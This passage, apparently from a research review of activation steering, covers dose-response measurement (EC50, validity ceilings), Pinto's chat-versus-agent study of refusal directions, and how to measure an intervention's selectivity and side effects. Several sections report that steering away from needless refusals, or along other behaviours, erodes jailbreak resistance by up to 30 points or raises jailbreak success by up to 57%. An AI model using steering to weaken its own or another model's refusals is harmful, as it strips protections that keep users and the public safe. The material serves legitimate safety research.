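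Single ratios are nonetheless common. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports that training on human feedback multiplied the effect of steering by 1.21 in Gemma-2, 1.33 in Llama-3.2 and 1.01 in Qwen2.5. A reader cannot tell from these ratios alone whether the trained Llama responds to smaller doses or has a larger maximum response. Tan and colleagues' relative steerability is also a single ratio, though it compares slopes over a range of multipliers.

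### Pinto's comparison of chat and agent

In July 2026, Pinto reported gain ratios for directions that change how often a model refuses requests. The ratios ranged from 0.43 in Yi-1.5-9B, which Pinto classed as an attenuator, to 2.00 in Gemma-2-9B, classed as an amplifier. In a revised version of the paper, Pinto argues that such labels mostly reflect the dose used to measure the ratio, and compares EC50s instead.

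The revised study covers six models and eight combinations of model and task, where the task is to raise or lower the refusal rate. In the chat setting, the model receives a single request. In the agent setting, it receives an identically worded request inside ReAct, a format in which a model alternates between written thoughts, tool calls and tool results. The tools are dummies that always return the same values. The agent prompt is three to five times as long as the chat prompt. It also lacks the chat prompt's instruction encouraging compliance, so the two settings differ in more than format.

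For each combination, Pinto used 200 prompts and swept the dose in both settings. The controls were at least five random directions of the same length. Each sweep had to include at least five doses that spanned at least a fourfold range and fell on both sides of the EC50. In the data behind the July version, 25 combinations of model, task and layer had several doses in both settings, but only one met this rule. Some of the old sweeps had only two doses, about 10% apart and close to the point where the effect stops growing.

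Pinto then fitted a logistic curve to each setting and took the difference between the midpoints:

$$\Delta \mathrm{EC}_{50} = \mathrm{EC}_{50,\text{agent}} - \mathrm{EC}_{50,\text{chat}}$$

A negative value means that a smaller dose is enough in the agent, as in the worked example, where the value is 6 − 10 = −4. The table gives results for five of the eight combinations, with intervals that Pinto calculated by resampling the prompts 10,000 times.

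| Model | Steering meant to | Shift in EC50 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | raise refusal | +1.01 | +0.78 to +1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | raise refusal | −0.24 | −1.30 to +0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | raise refusal | −12.37 | −13.73 to −10.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | lower refusal | −10.86 | −15.81 to −4.61 |
| OLMo-2-7B | lower refusal | −5.50 | −7.85 to −3.18 |

Pinto later added Gemma-3-12B, steered towards refusal, which shifted by −886. The last two combinations failed a validity test, so the conclusions exclude them. Steering was less potent in the agent for Llama, more potent for most of the others, and about the same for Qwen2.5-3B.

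The sizes of these shifts are not comparable across models, because a dose of 1 is a different size relative to the residual stream in each. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured the stream's average length at a middle layer as 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B and 267 in Qwen2.5-7B. If Pinto's layers are similar, the Llama shift is about 11% of the stream's length and the Qwen shift about 5%, so the Llama shift is probably the larger change even though its raw value is smaller. Pinto also uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two EC50s, which does not depend on the units.

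Pinto recalculated the old gain ratio on the new sweeps. In all five combinations where it could be compared across doses, the ratio was above 1 at one dose and below 1 at another. The data also contained a real case of opposite shifts with the same ratio. Llama was the only valid combination with a positive shift. In nine of the 80 comparisons between Llama and combinations with negative shifts, the intervals for the gain ratio overlapped, and in five of those nine both intervals were also narrow. This proves that the ratio can fail to distinguish opposite shifts, but not that this is common.

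An experiment in the July version suggests that the ReAct format is the part of the agent setting that matters most. Pinto added the parts of the agent prompt to the chat prompt one at a time in Qwen2.5-7B. The instruction to write in the ReAct format accounted for almost all of the rise in the gain ratio, while the role description, tool descriptions and tool results had no clear effect. The experiment used the flawed gain ratio at a single dose, but a later analysis of Gemma-2-9B also traced the shift in EC50 to the format.

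### Whether the maximum effect changed

The fitted curves levelled off at nearly the same height in chat and in the agent. Efficacy is the distance from the unsteered level to the final one, so efficacy as well as potency may have changed if the unsteered levels differed.

In the July version, Qwen2.5-7B without steering refused 72% of a set of requests in chat and 61% of the same requests in the agent. If strong steering drives both rates to zero, the largest possible reduction is 72 percentage points in chat and 61 in the agent. Efficacy measured this way is 15% lower in the agent simply because there was less refusal to remove. Pinto acknowledges this problem and notes that for four of the ten curves, the experiment gives only a lower limit on the largest usable effect. The study is therefore much better evidence about potency than about efficacy.

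### The validity ceiling

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that at very high doses the output no longer depends on the prompt. The chat and agent settings must therefore give the same result in that range, so an EC50 estimated from that range would not measure how the settings differ.

Pinto therefore defined a validity ceiling, the dose at which the two settings stop being distinguishable. The excess at each dose is the difference in success rate between chat and agent, minus the median difference for the random directions. The ceiling is the first dose above the peak excess where the excess is zero or less. Suppose the settings differ by 30 points at dose 8, 15 points at dose 16 and 2 points at dose 32, while the median differences for random directions are 3, 5 and 4 points. The excess is 27, then 10, then −2, so the ceiling is 32. The search has to start above the peak because the settings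 also look alike at very low doses, where steering has little effect.

A combination counts only if both EC50s lie below the ceiling. The ceiling in Llama was 9. Three combinations had no ceiling because the excess never fell to zero at any dose tested, so they passed.

One of the two that failed was OLMo-2-7B steered towards refusal, which had a large positive shift. The shift was an artefact of incoherent output. Pinto's analysis dropped incoherent responses before fitting the curves. At dose 43, none of the 200 chat responses were coherent, so the chat curve had no point at that dose. In the agent, two of the 200 were coherent, so its curve kept the point. The fit gave more weight to doses with less uncertainty, but two responses were too few to calculate an uncertainty. The code replaced the missing value with the smallest uncertainty it allowed, which gave this point the most weight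 even though it had the least data.

If this combination had counted, it would have been a second positive shift alongside Llama's, making Pinto's claim that shifts go both ways look stronger than it was. Pinto found the problem by fitting a separate curve to coherence and comparing the EC50 with the dose at which half the output had collapsed.

Bhandari and Wade encountered a similar artefact in a different experiment. They steered four models to write longer or shorter reasoning and measured the median length of the responses that ended normally, recording zero if none did. They then searched for the half-effect dose, which produced half of the largest change from the unsteered length. In three of the four models, the largest change was the drop to zero when the output collapsed. They were therefore searching for a shorter response on the side of the curve where steering was meant to lengthen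 it, and every half-effect dose they found lay between the last dose with usable responses and the first with none.

To fix this, they excluded any dose at which more than 10% of responses failed and took the largest effect among the remaining doses as the maximum. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the standard deviation of the half-effect dose over five repetitions from 18 to 8. A reader could not have spotted either artefact from the half-effect dose alone and would also have needed the share of failed responses at each dose.

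### How firm the shifts are

The direction of Pinto's shifts is more reliable than their size. When Pinto replaced the logistic function with other S-shaped curves, the estimated shift varied by up to a factor of three. The logistic function also fit best in only one of the five combinations in the table.

The claim that potency can fall as well as rise rests on Llama alone, and even the direction of Llama's shift is uncertain. Pinto's main analysis includes doses at and above the ceiling. Without them, Llama's shift is still positive, meaning lower potency, but its interval includes zero. The shift is also positive when no curve is fitted. That Llama is the only such case is weak evidence about how often potency falls, because the design was less able to detect positive shifts than negative ones.

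Pinto also tested whether a change in potency describes the data better than a change in efficacy. The potency model stretched the chat curve along the dose axis to match the agent curve, and the efficacy model stretched it vertically, with the same number of parameters. The potency model fitted better in all five combinations. Without the doses at and above the ceiling, it still fitted clearly better in three. The two models then fitted about equally well for Qwen2.5-7B steered away from refusal, and the efficacy model fitted slightly better for OLMo-2-7B, though within the margin of error.

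Pinto found that the dose for 25% of the effect and the dose for 75% shift by different amounts between chat and agent, so the agent curve is not simply the chat curve moved sideways. The two curves may still differ by a constant ratio, as they do in the worked example. There, the 25% doses differ by 2.3 and the 75% doses by 6.9, but the agent dose is always 0.6 times the chat dose for the same fraction of each setting's own maximum. Testing the ratio of the doses would therefore be more informative. Without that test, the shift in EC50 describes the curves only at their midpoints, and the change at other points may be larger or smaller.

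Some simpler explanations do not fully account for the shifts in dose. Most models needed a smaller dose in the agent than in chat. If the agent prompt had increased the norm of the residual stream, the same push would have been relatively smaller and every model would have needed a larger dose. The same dose setting might also move the activations by different amounts in chat and in the agent, but correcting for this in the three combinations Pinto measured did not reverse any shift. Steering also acts at more tokens in the agent. When Pinto matched the token positions where it acted, the shift became smaller but kept its direction.

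Pinto tried to predict the shifts from measurements on the prompt, before the model generated any text, but the attempt failed. Under one choice of scale, the forecast predicted four known shifts with an average error of 0.28, compared with 9.39 for guessing the mean. But under every scale that Pinto judged defensible in an audit, it did worse than guessing the mean. Pinto then registered a prediction for a model family outside the study, and it was wrong. Researchers who move a steering direction into an agent still have to repeat the sweep there.

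Pinto, an independent researcher, is the only researcher behind this work, and nobody else seems to have replicated it yet. An automated research system wrote most of the analysis plans, ran the experiments and scored the results, while Pinto chose the questions and reviewed the work. Pinto is unusually open about the paper's errors, including several in the July version, but a second team still needs to replicate the results with its own code.

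### Other changes of setting

Bhandari and Wade compared full-precision models with compressed versions, which store the weights in 8 or 4 bits. They looked for the dose at which each version reached the same change in sentiment, without fitting curves. The compressed versions needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the full-precision dose, with no consistent increase or decrease, so compression had little effect on potency. Bhandari and Wade computed a new steering vector for each compressed version, as someone using that version would, and the new vectors were almost parallel to the originals.

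Comparing doses that produce the same effect avoids having to choose a curve, but it does not fully separate potency from efficacy. In the worked example, an effect of 0.5 requires a dose of 10 in chat and 7.2 in the agent. The ratio of these doses is 0.72, while the ratio of the EC50s is 0.6. The ratios differ because the agent has a lower maximum effect, so 0.5 is a larger share of it. No dose in the agent would produce an effect of 0.9.

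The intervention strength needed to reach a fixed target also depends on the model's behaviour before the intervention. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) studies how models represent short and long time horizons, and reports the steering coefficient at which the probability of a long-horizon answer reaches one half. The median coefficient was 0.33 when the prompt made the horizon explicit and 0.47 when it was only implied. With implicit prompts, Gemma2-2B already gave the long-horizon answer a probability of 0.93 without steering, so it had no such coefficient. The fitted function had only two parameters, midpoint and steepness, so it could not represent a change in the maximum.

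Sometimes the effect almost disappears in the new setting. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar steered models on questions that tempt people into errors such as ignoring base rates. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of tempting wrong answers rose steadily from 31% at dose +5 to 69% at dose −5. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model of the same design trained on the output of a reasoning model, the share changed by only about 5 percentage points across the full range of doses at one of the layers tested, with no consistent trend.

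This could be a loss of efficacy, but a large loss of potency would look much the same. A direction with an EC50 of 25 and a steepness of 2 shows less than 4% of its full effect at dose 5. Liu and Sreedhar do not rule out that a calibrated intervention would work. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to raise the dose until the behaviour changed or the output broke down. If the output broke down first, the direction would have no useful efficacy in that model, whatever its theoretical maximum effect.

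## What it means for an intervention to be selective

A direction can keep its full effect in a new setting and still be a poor tool because it changes other behaviours too. Selectivity depends on how an intervention affects both the target and the control behaviours, while efficacy depends only on the target. A direction that lowers a formality score by 0.3 has the same efficacy whether or not it also makes the text less accurate. Selectivity also differs from robustness, which is whether a result holds when the inputs change. Selectivity may itself not be robust, since an intervention can leave a control behaviour intact on ordinary prompts but damage it on unusual ones.

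Selectivity has another meaning for probes trained to read a property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations. A flexible probe can score well by memorising which words go with which labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore also trained probes on a second task with random labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one, so a probe that scores 97% and 92% has a selectivity of 5 points. This test involves no intervention on the model, so a selective probe is no evidence that steering along its direction would be selective.

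Some researchers also call an effect specific if other directions of the same length do not produce it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a task direction with four others, three built from other material and one random. In a Llama model, the task direction had a normalised effect of 0.824, and the others had at most 0.085. In a Qwen model, the task direction had an effect of 0.544, but the three directions built from other material had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. The random direction reached only 0.175, so a matched random control alone would have made the effect look specific. This kind of test shows whether other directions produce the same effect, but it does not measure what else the task direction changes.

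### A ratio and its comparison set

Barez and colleagues measure selectivity, which they call specificity, as the target's share of all the measured effects:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|e_0|}{|e_0| + |e_1| + \dots + |e_n|}$$

Here $e_0$ is the intervention's average effect on the target behaviour, and $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are its average effects on the $n$ controls. Suppose $e_0 = 0.60$.

| Controls | Calculation | Score |
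|---|---|---|
| Three, with effects of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.75 |
| The same without the first | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.86 |
| All three, plus ten more at 0.05 | 0.60 / 1.30 | 0.46 |

The intervention is the same in every row. Testing more behaviours lowers the score, and dropping a control that the intervention affects raises it, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same controls. Even controls that the intervention doesn't affect lower the score, because noise makes their measured effects differ from zero. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.02, each unaffected control adds about 0.016 to the denominator on average, and a hundred of them would lower the score from 0.75 to about 0.25.

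Dividing the target effect by the average control effect has the opposite fault, because adding mild controls makes the intervention look better. The ratio is 9 with the original three controls and about 11 with all thirteen. It also hides the size of the target effect, since an intervention whose effects were all a hundred times smaller would have the same ratio. It is more informative to report the target effect beside the largest control effect and to name the behaviour on which that control effect occurred.

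Averaging can hide side effects as well as reversed effects on the target. If steering raises a control score by 0.40 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.40 on the other half, the average effect is zero and the ratio shows no effect on that behaviour. Taking the absolute value for each prompt before averaging gives 0.40, but noise also raises this average, so it needs a matched random control. Accuracy can hide changes in the same way, since it stays the same if steering corrects 10% of a model's answers and makes another 10% wrong.

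### Three levels of control behaviour

No formula for selectivity can make up for poorly chosen controls. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) warns that a direction can pass the test for its target behaviour and still make a model's answers less factual or affect its refusals. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) sorts controls into three levels and applies them to two uses of steering.

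| | Reducing needless refusals | Making answers follow a supplied passage |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Comply with harmless requests that look harmful | Use the passage when it contradicts what the model learned in training |
| General abilities | Exam questions, arithmetic problems, fluency | The same |
| Closely related behaviour | Refuse harmful requests | Answer correctly when there is no passage |
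| Related behaviour under changed inputs | Refuse harmful requests that come with a jailbreak | Answer correctly beside an irrelevant passage |

Of the twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks reviewed, only two included any test at the second level, and none included a test at the third.

The experiments covered five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts one average activation from another, much as contrastive activation addition does. Two others train a direction to make the desired responses more likely, one uses the weights of a linear classifier as the direction, and the last removes part of a control direction from the target direction. Each method used 256 training examples. In the main experiments, these included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the direction would preserve the model's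 tendency to refuse such requests.

The table gives the results for difference in means on needless refusals. The first two columns show the share of harmless requests the model complied with and its accuracy on the exam questions. The last two show safety, which is one minus the harmfulness score a separate classifier gave the replies.

| Model | Harmless requests | Exam questions | Harmful requests | Harmful requests with a jailbreak |
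|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Goyal and Daumé found that safety against jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method. Safety on plain harmful requests mostly stayed within a few points of its starting value, but it fell by 7 to 10 points in four combinations. General abilities declined significantly in only one combination, where a trained vector in Qwen cut exam accuracy from 0.62 to 0.33.

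The good results at the first two levels are less reassuring than they look. Llama-3.1-8B's exam accuracy fell by seven points, but each general test had only 500 questions, too few for that fall to be statistically significant. Gemma scored zero on the arithmetic problems before steering, mainly because it ignored the required answer format, so steering could not lower its score. More lenient marking also showed little difference. At the second level, the steering strength was chosen to best separate compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones on validation data. This selected for good behaviour on plain harmful requests, but not under jailbreaks.

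Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations of each kind of request in two dimensions to explain the failure. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A direction that makes the model comply with requests it represents as harmless would then also make it comply with jailbroken ones. This explanation is plausible, but a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the activation space, and they did not test the explanation with an intervention.

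The second case study paired each question with a passage altered to give a false answer. For example, one passage names the Duke Blue Devils as the 1994 college basketball champions, when the Arkansas Razorbacks actually won. Steering raised the share of answers that matched the altered passage by 8 to 27 points. Without a passage, accuracy changed by between −7 and +5 points. When the passage covered a related but irrelevant subject, such as the 1996 championship, accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points. Gemma's accuracy in that condition was only 0.14 before steering, and steering with difference in means reduced it to 0.01.

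This second failure may have more to do with the target than with a neighbouring behaviour. The training examples contrasted using a passage with ignoring it, and the passage was always relevant, so they fit both "use the passage" and "use the passage if it is relevant". The directions seem to have captured something closer to the first. Telling the two apart requires testing with an irrelevant passage, since more exam questions would not help.

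### Changing one fact and leaving its neighbours

The RAVEL test applies the same idea to what a model knows about an entity. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, take a prompt about Paris and patch in one feature from a run on Tokyo. If the feature represents only the continent, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still say that Parisians speak French. The Cause score is the share of prompts on which the chosen attribute changes to Tokyo's value. The Iso score is the share on which the other attributes stay the same, and the overall score is the average of the two:

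$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

Huang and colleagues compared eight ways of finding features in Llama2-7B, using a test that covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
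| The same, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50%, because its Cause would be 0 and its Iso would be 1. The best method therefore scores only 10 to 16 points higher than doing nothing, and the sparse autoencoder scores lower than doing nothing. Averaging makes a weak but harmless intervention look as good as a strong but destructive one, so Cause and Iso should be reported separately. When a feature takes up more dimensions, Cause generally rises and Iso falls. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses the same two scores.

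With every supervised method tested, changing a city's country also tended to change its language, and changing its latitude also changed its longitude. Language and continent, however, could be changed independently. Before the extra training, changing the continent changed the time zone in 62% of cases. The extra training greatly reduced such effects.

Some of these changes may not be errors. If an intervention makes a model place Paris in Japan, the model should also place it in Asia. Whether the language should change too is less clear, since a city can change country and keep its language. Researchers have to decide which changes follow from the intended one before they count the rest as side effects. RAVEL counts every other change as a side effect, so a model that answers consistently may be unable to reach its top score.

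### Comparing the model with its earlier self

Researchers who edit facts in a model's weights call a similar requirement locality. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines it as unchanged responses to queries unrelated to the edit. The paper pairs locality with two measures of the intended effect: whether the model gives the new answer, and whether it still does so when the question is reworded.

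A common version of the test uses neighbouring facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes how this works in the CounterFact dataset, where an edit passes on a neighbouring prompt if the model still gives the original answer a higher probability than the new one. Suppose an edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a neighbouring prompt asks where the Louvre is. If the probabilities are 0.90 for Paris and 0.01 for Rome before the edit, and 0.45 and 0.40 after it, the edit passes, even though the model is now almost as likely to answer Rome as Paris.

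*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) objects to tests of this kind because they rely on correct answers. They can give a high score even when the model's behaviour on unrelated queries has changed substantially. For example, replacing one wrong answer with another leaves the model's accuracy the same. The paper proposes measuring how similar the model's behaviour is before and after the edit, which requires no correct answers. The results also depend on the choice of queries. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) found that most editing methods looked harmless on general exam questions, while queries written to test locality showed clearer differences between them.

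Zhang's off-target preservation score makes the same kind of comparison for steering. It averages, over prompts, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_z p(z) \log \frac{p(z)}{p'(z)}$$

Here $p(z)$ is the unsteered model's probability for token $z$ and $p'(z)$ is the steered model's. The divergence is never negative, so opposite changes on different prompts cannot cancel. Zhang's tolerance was 0.001. If there were only two possible tokens, each with probability 0.5, a divergence of 0.001 would allow one token's probability to rise to about 0.522, and a divergence of 0.5 would allow it to rise to about 0.90.

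The interventions on exam answers had average divergences of 0.11 to 0.58, which is 110 to 580 times the tolerance of 0.001. The 32 test prompts were also exam questions, so these interventions were tested close to their own target. The intervention on refusal that came nearest to meeting the tolerance had an average divergence of 0.00108. Its average across prompts met the tolerance in four of eight runs, but every prompt met it in only two. Requiring every prompt to meet the tolerance is the better criterion for a researcher who cares about rare failures.

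The divergence shows that something changed but not whether the change matters. Swapping "big" for "large" can produce the same divergence as swapping "yes" for "no". The divergence is therefore most useful as a first check, followed by tests of particular behaviours.

### Separating side effects from missing the target

An output can differ from what the user wanted because the target behaviour changed by the wrong amount or because something else changed. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) calculates these two errors separately. Its experiments steer models with written instructions and fine-tuning, but the calculation works for any intervention. Each text is a point whose coordinates are measured properties, each scaled from 0 to 1. The paper uses reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The original text is at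 $z_0$, the user's goal at $z^*$ and the model's output at $\hat z$.

Miscalibration is the error along the line from the starting point $z_0$ to the target $z^*$, divided by the length of the requested change. The side-effect score is the output's distance from that line, divided by the length of the actual change. Suppose a user asks for reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, but both rise by 0.3. Miscalibration is (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.25. The actual change has length $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.42$, so the side-effect score is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

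The best Llama model tested, with 70 billion parameters, had a median side-effect score of 0.718. Larger and newer models generally had lower miscalibration, but their side effects stayed high. For example, when a user asked only for text that was harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B also tended to make it more formal. Someone studying the formality direction could use the same calculation to measure how much of the change in the text is in reading level.

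Miscalibration and side effects need to be reported together because training can reduce one while increasing the other. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward for low total error in reading difficulty and formality. Average miscalibration fell from 0.986 to 0.294, but the side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model's score was low partly because it had copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, and a copy has no side effects. When the reward penalised only side effects, their score fell to 0.025, but miscalibration rose to 1.463, which is worse than the score of 1 for leaving the text unchanged.

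The scores cover only the chosen properties. A rewrite that got a fact wrong but matched the requested difficulty and formality would score perfectly.

### Building selectivity in

One way to protect a control behaviour is to include examples of it in the data used to compute the direction. This made little difference when Goyal and Daumé tested interventions on needless refusals. Across their four models, difference in means reduced safety against jailbreaks by an average of 19 points with such examples and 18 without them.

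Another way is to remove the part of the steering direction that points along a control direction. If $v$ is the target direction and $c$ the control direction, both of length one, the new direction is

$$v_\perp = v - (v \cdot c)\, c$$

Adding $v_\perp$ leaves the measurement along $c$ unchanged at the layer where the researcher steers, but it pushes the activations less far along $v$. If the cosine between $v$ and $c$ is 0.6, $v_\perp$ has a length of 0.8. Even after rescaling it to length one, a researcher needs 1.25 times the dose to move the activations as far along $v$ as steering with $v$ itself would. At a cosine of 0.84, the factor is 1.84. Later layers are not linear, so they can still turn a push at right angles to $c$ into a change in the control behaviour.

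Goyal and Daumé tested a partial version. They took a direction for needless refusal, subtracted a fraction of its overlap with a direction for justified refusal, and ablated what was left. The table compares the resulting changes, averaged over the four models, with those for difference in means.

| Average change, in percentage points | Difference in means | Partial orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|
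| Compliance with harmless requests | +17 | +13 |
| The same on a second, harder set | +25 | +35 |
| Safety on harmful requests | −3 | +2 |
| Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak | −19 | −14 |

The method preserved the control behaviour on ordinary inputs, as intended, but about three quarters of the loss remained under jailbreaks. On the first set of harmless requests, the benefit was smaller to a similar degree as the loss. On the harder set, the benefit was larger, mainly because of Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the overlap, because the two methods differ in more than orthogonality, with one adding a direction and the other ablating one.

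Removing the overlap is harder when the target and control behaviours are closely related. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a model giving up a correct answer under user pressure alone and correcting a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task reduced giving in to pressure by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced correction in response to evidence by 49 to 54 points. The steering directions for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 in most layers.

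They then steered four models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with the original directions and with versions made orthogonal to each other. They call a setting selective if yielding to pressure does not increase and both measures of correct updating improve. With the orthogonal versions, the number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10 out of 36, increasing in three models but falling from two to one in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-3-4B, the setting they chose as best used the original directions. It reduced yielding by 10.3 points and raised the two measures of updating by 6.2 and 9.9.

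These counts are weak evidence, because the criterion depends only on the direction of each change. If the three changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, an average of 4.5 of the 36 settings would pass by chance. The two measures of updating use the same evidence and probably move together, which could raise that average to as much as 9. Qwen3-8B's only selective setting left yielding unchanged and improved each measure of updating by 1.3 points. Ma and colleagues describe the gains as modest and the experiment as preliminary.

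Making two directions orthogonal to each other can also achieve less than it seems to. Suppose a researcher adds the updating direction and subtracts the yielding direction at equal strength, and the two have a cosine of 0.6. Orthogonalising each direction against the other and rescaling both to length one doubles the length of the combined push but doesn't change its direction. Any difference in the results would then come from the added strength, which testing the original directions at a range of strengths would reveal.

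Other methods make selectivity part of the optimisation. The extra training in RAVEL does this and raised the score by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 on new prompts. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) fixes the cosine between the steered activation and the target direction, keeps the activation's length constant, and looks for the activation that changes least along all other meaningful directions. Because the intended effect is fixed, the method can't reduce side effects simply by steering less. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) checks for the same problem in steering vectors constrained to limit their effect on safety. On multiple-choice questions, the constraint reduced the intended effect by at most about one percentage point, but this was measured by the probability of a single answer token, which is a narrow measure of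 behaviour.

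## Why side effects occur and how fixed sets of tests measure them

An intervention can change a control behaviour through at least four mechanisms. Its direction may overlap with the direction for another behaviour, or the component it targets may contribute to several behaviours. A strong intervention may also move activations outside the range that later layers received in training, and other components may change what they do after an ablation. Several of these mechanisms can operate in one experiment, but they should produce different patterns, so a researcher can sometimes tell them apart. Fixed sets of tests measure how much each behaviour on a list changes, whatever the cause.

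### Overlapping directions

Suppose later layers read a control behaviour from the residual stream along a direction $c$ of length one. Steering at strength $\alpha$ along a unit vector $v$ changes that reading by

$$c \cdot h' - c \cdot h = \alpha\,(v \cdot c)$$

A side effect caused by overlap should therefore change sign when the steering does and, at low doses, grow in proportion to the dose.

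Steering vectors for one behaviour can affect refusal in this way. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that they could raise the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour. The paper attributes this to overlap with the part of the activation space that represents refusal. A 2026 workshop paper on the website of MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, supports this explanation. Its method finds a single direction and removes it from the steering vector. This restored much of the lost safety, even against kinds of attack that were new to the method, and preserved the intended effect. Removing one direction would probably not have restored safety if steering had simply disrupted the model.

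### Components that serve several behaviours

Removing the overlap does not help when two behaviours depend on the same component. For example, a model might use a single direction, representing how expert the user seems, to decide both how technical an answer should be and whether to include safety warnings. Steering along that direction to get more technical answers would also reduce the warnings. Removing the part of the vector that affects warnings would leave nothing to make the answers more technical. In the Munich experiment, the intended effect survived the removal, which suggests overlap rather than a shared component.

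Test scores alone often cannot show whether an intervention changed a component that several abilities share or damaged the model more generally. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) amplified refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model then refused more harmless requests and scored lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It refused none of the test questions, so refusals do not explain the lower scores. Either the features also contribute to recall and reasoning, or the intervention pushed the activations too far for later layers to process them properly.

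### Activations outside their usual range

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure the intended change and the damage to the output separately. They take two answers to the same prompt, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review, and record the probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$ that the model gives them. Preference is how far the model favours one answer over the other. Utility is how likely the model is to give a valid answer at all, which they estimate from the two probabilities together:

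$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-} \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

Suppose steering changes the two probabilities from 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.018 and 0.0002. Preference rises from 1.1 to 4.5, but utility falls because the total probability drops from 0.04 to 0.018.

Their explanation starts from the idea that activations on ordinary text occupy only a small part of the activation space. Training has prepared the later layers for states in or near that region. Steering moves a state along a straight line, and a long enough line leaves the region. Xu and colleagues describe the consequence with a validity factor, which is close to 1 near the region and falls towards 0 far from it:

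$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

Here $m$ is the steering multiplier, $m_0$ is the multiplier at which validity is highest, and $L$ and $p$ set how quickly validity falls. Preference follows $(km + \beta)\,D(m) + b$, where $k$ measures how well the steering direction lines up with the preference. Utility follows $\beta_u D(m) + b_u$, with no term that grows with $m$, because they assume the steering direction is at right angles to utility. The table shows an invented case with $m_0 = 0$, $L = 4$, $p = 0.5$, $k = 1$, $\beta = b = 0$, $\beta_u = 6$ and $b_u = -3$.

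| Multiplier | Validity | Preference | Utility | Utility as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 2.37 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.24 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.79 | −0.32 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.94 | −1.54 | 0.18 |

Most of the gain in preference comes early. Going from 4 to 8 adds only 0.15 to preference but more than halves the probability of a valid answer.

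Xu and colleagues measured curves of this kind in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Preference changed almost linearly near zero, then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero and fell in both directions. The formulas explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. Fine-tuning part of the weights and scaling the change in the same way gave similar curves, so the trade-off is not limited to steering vectors.

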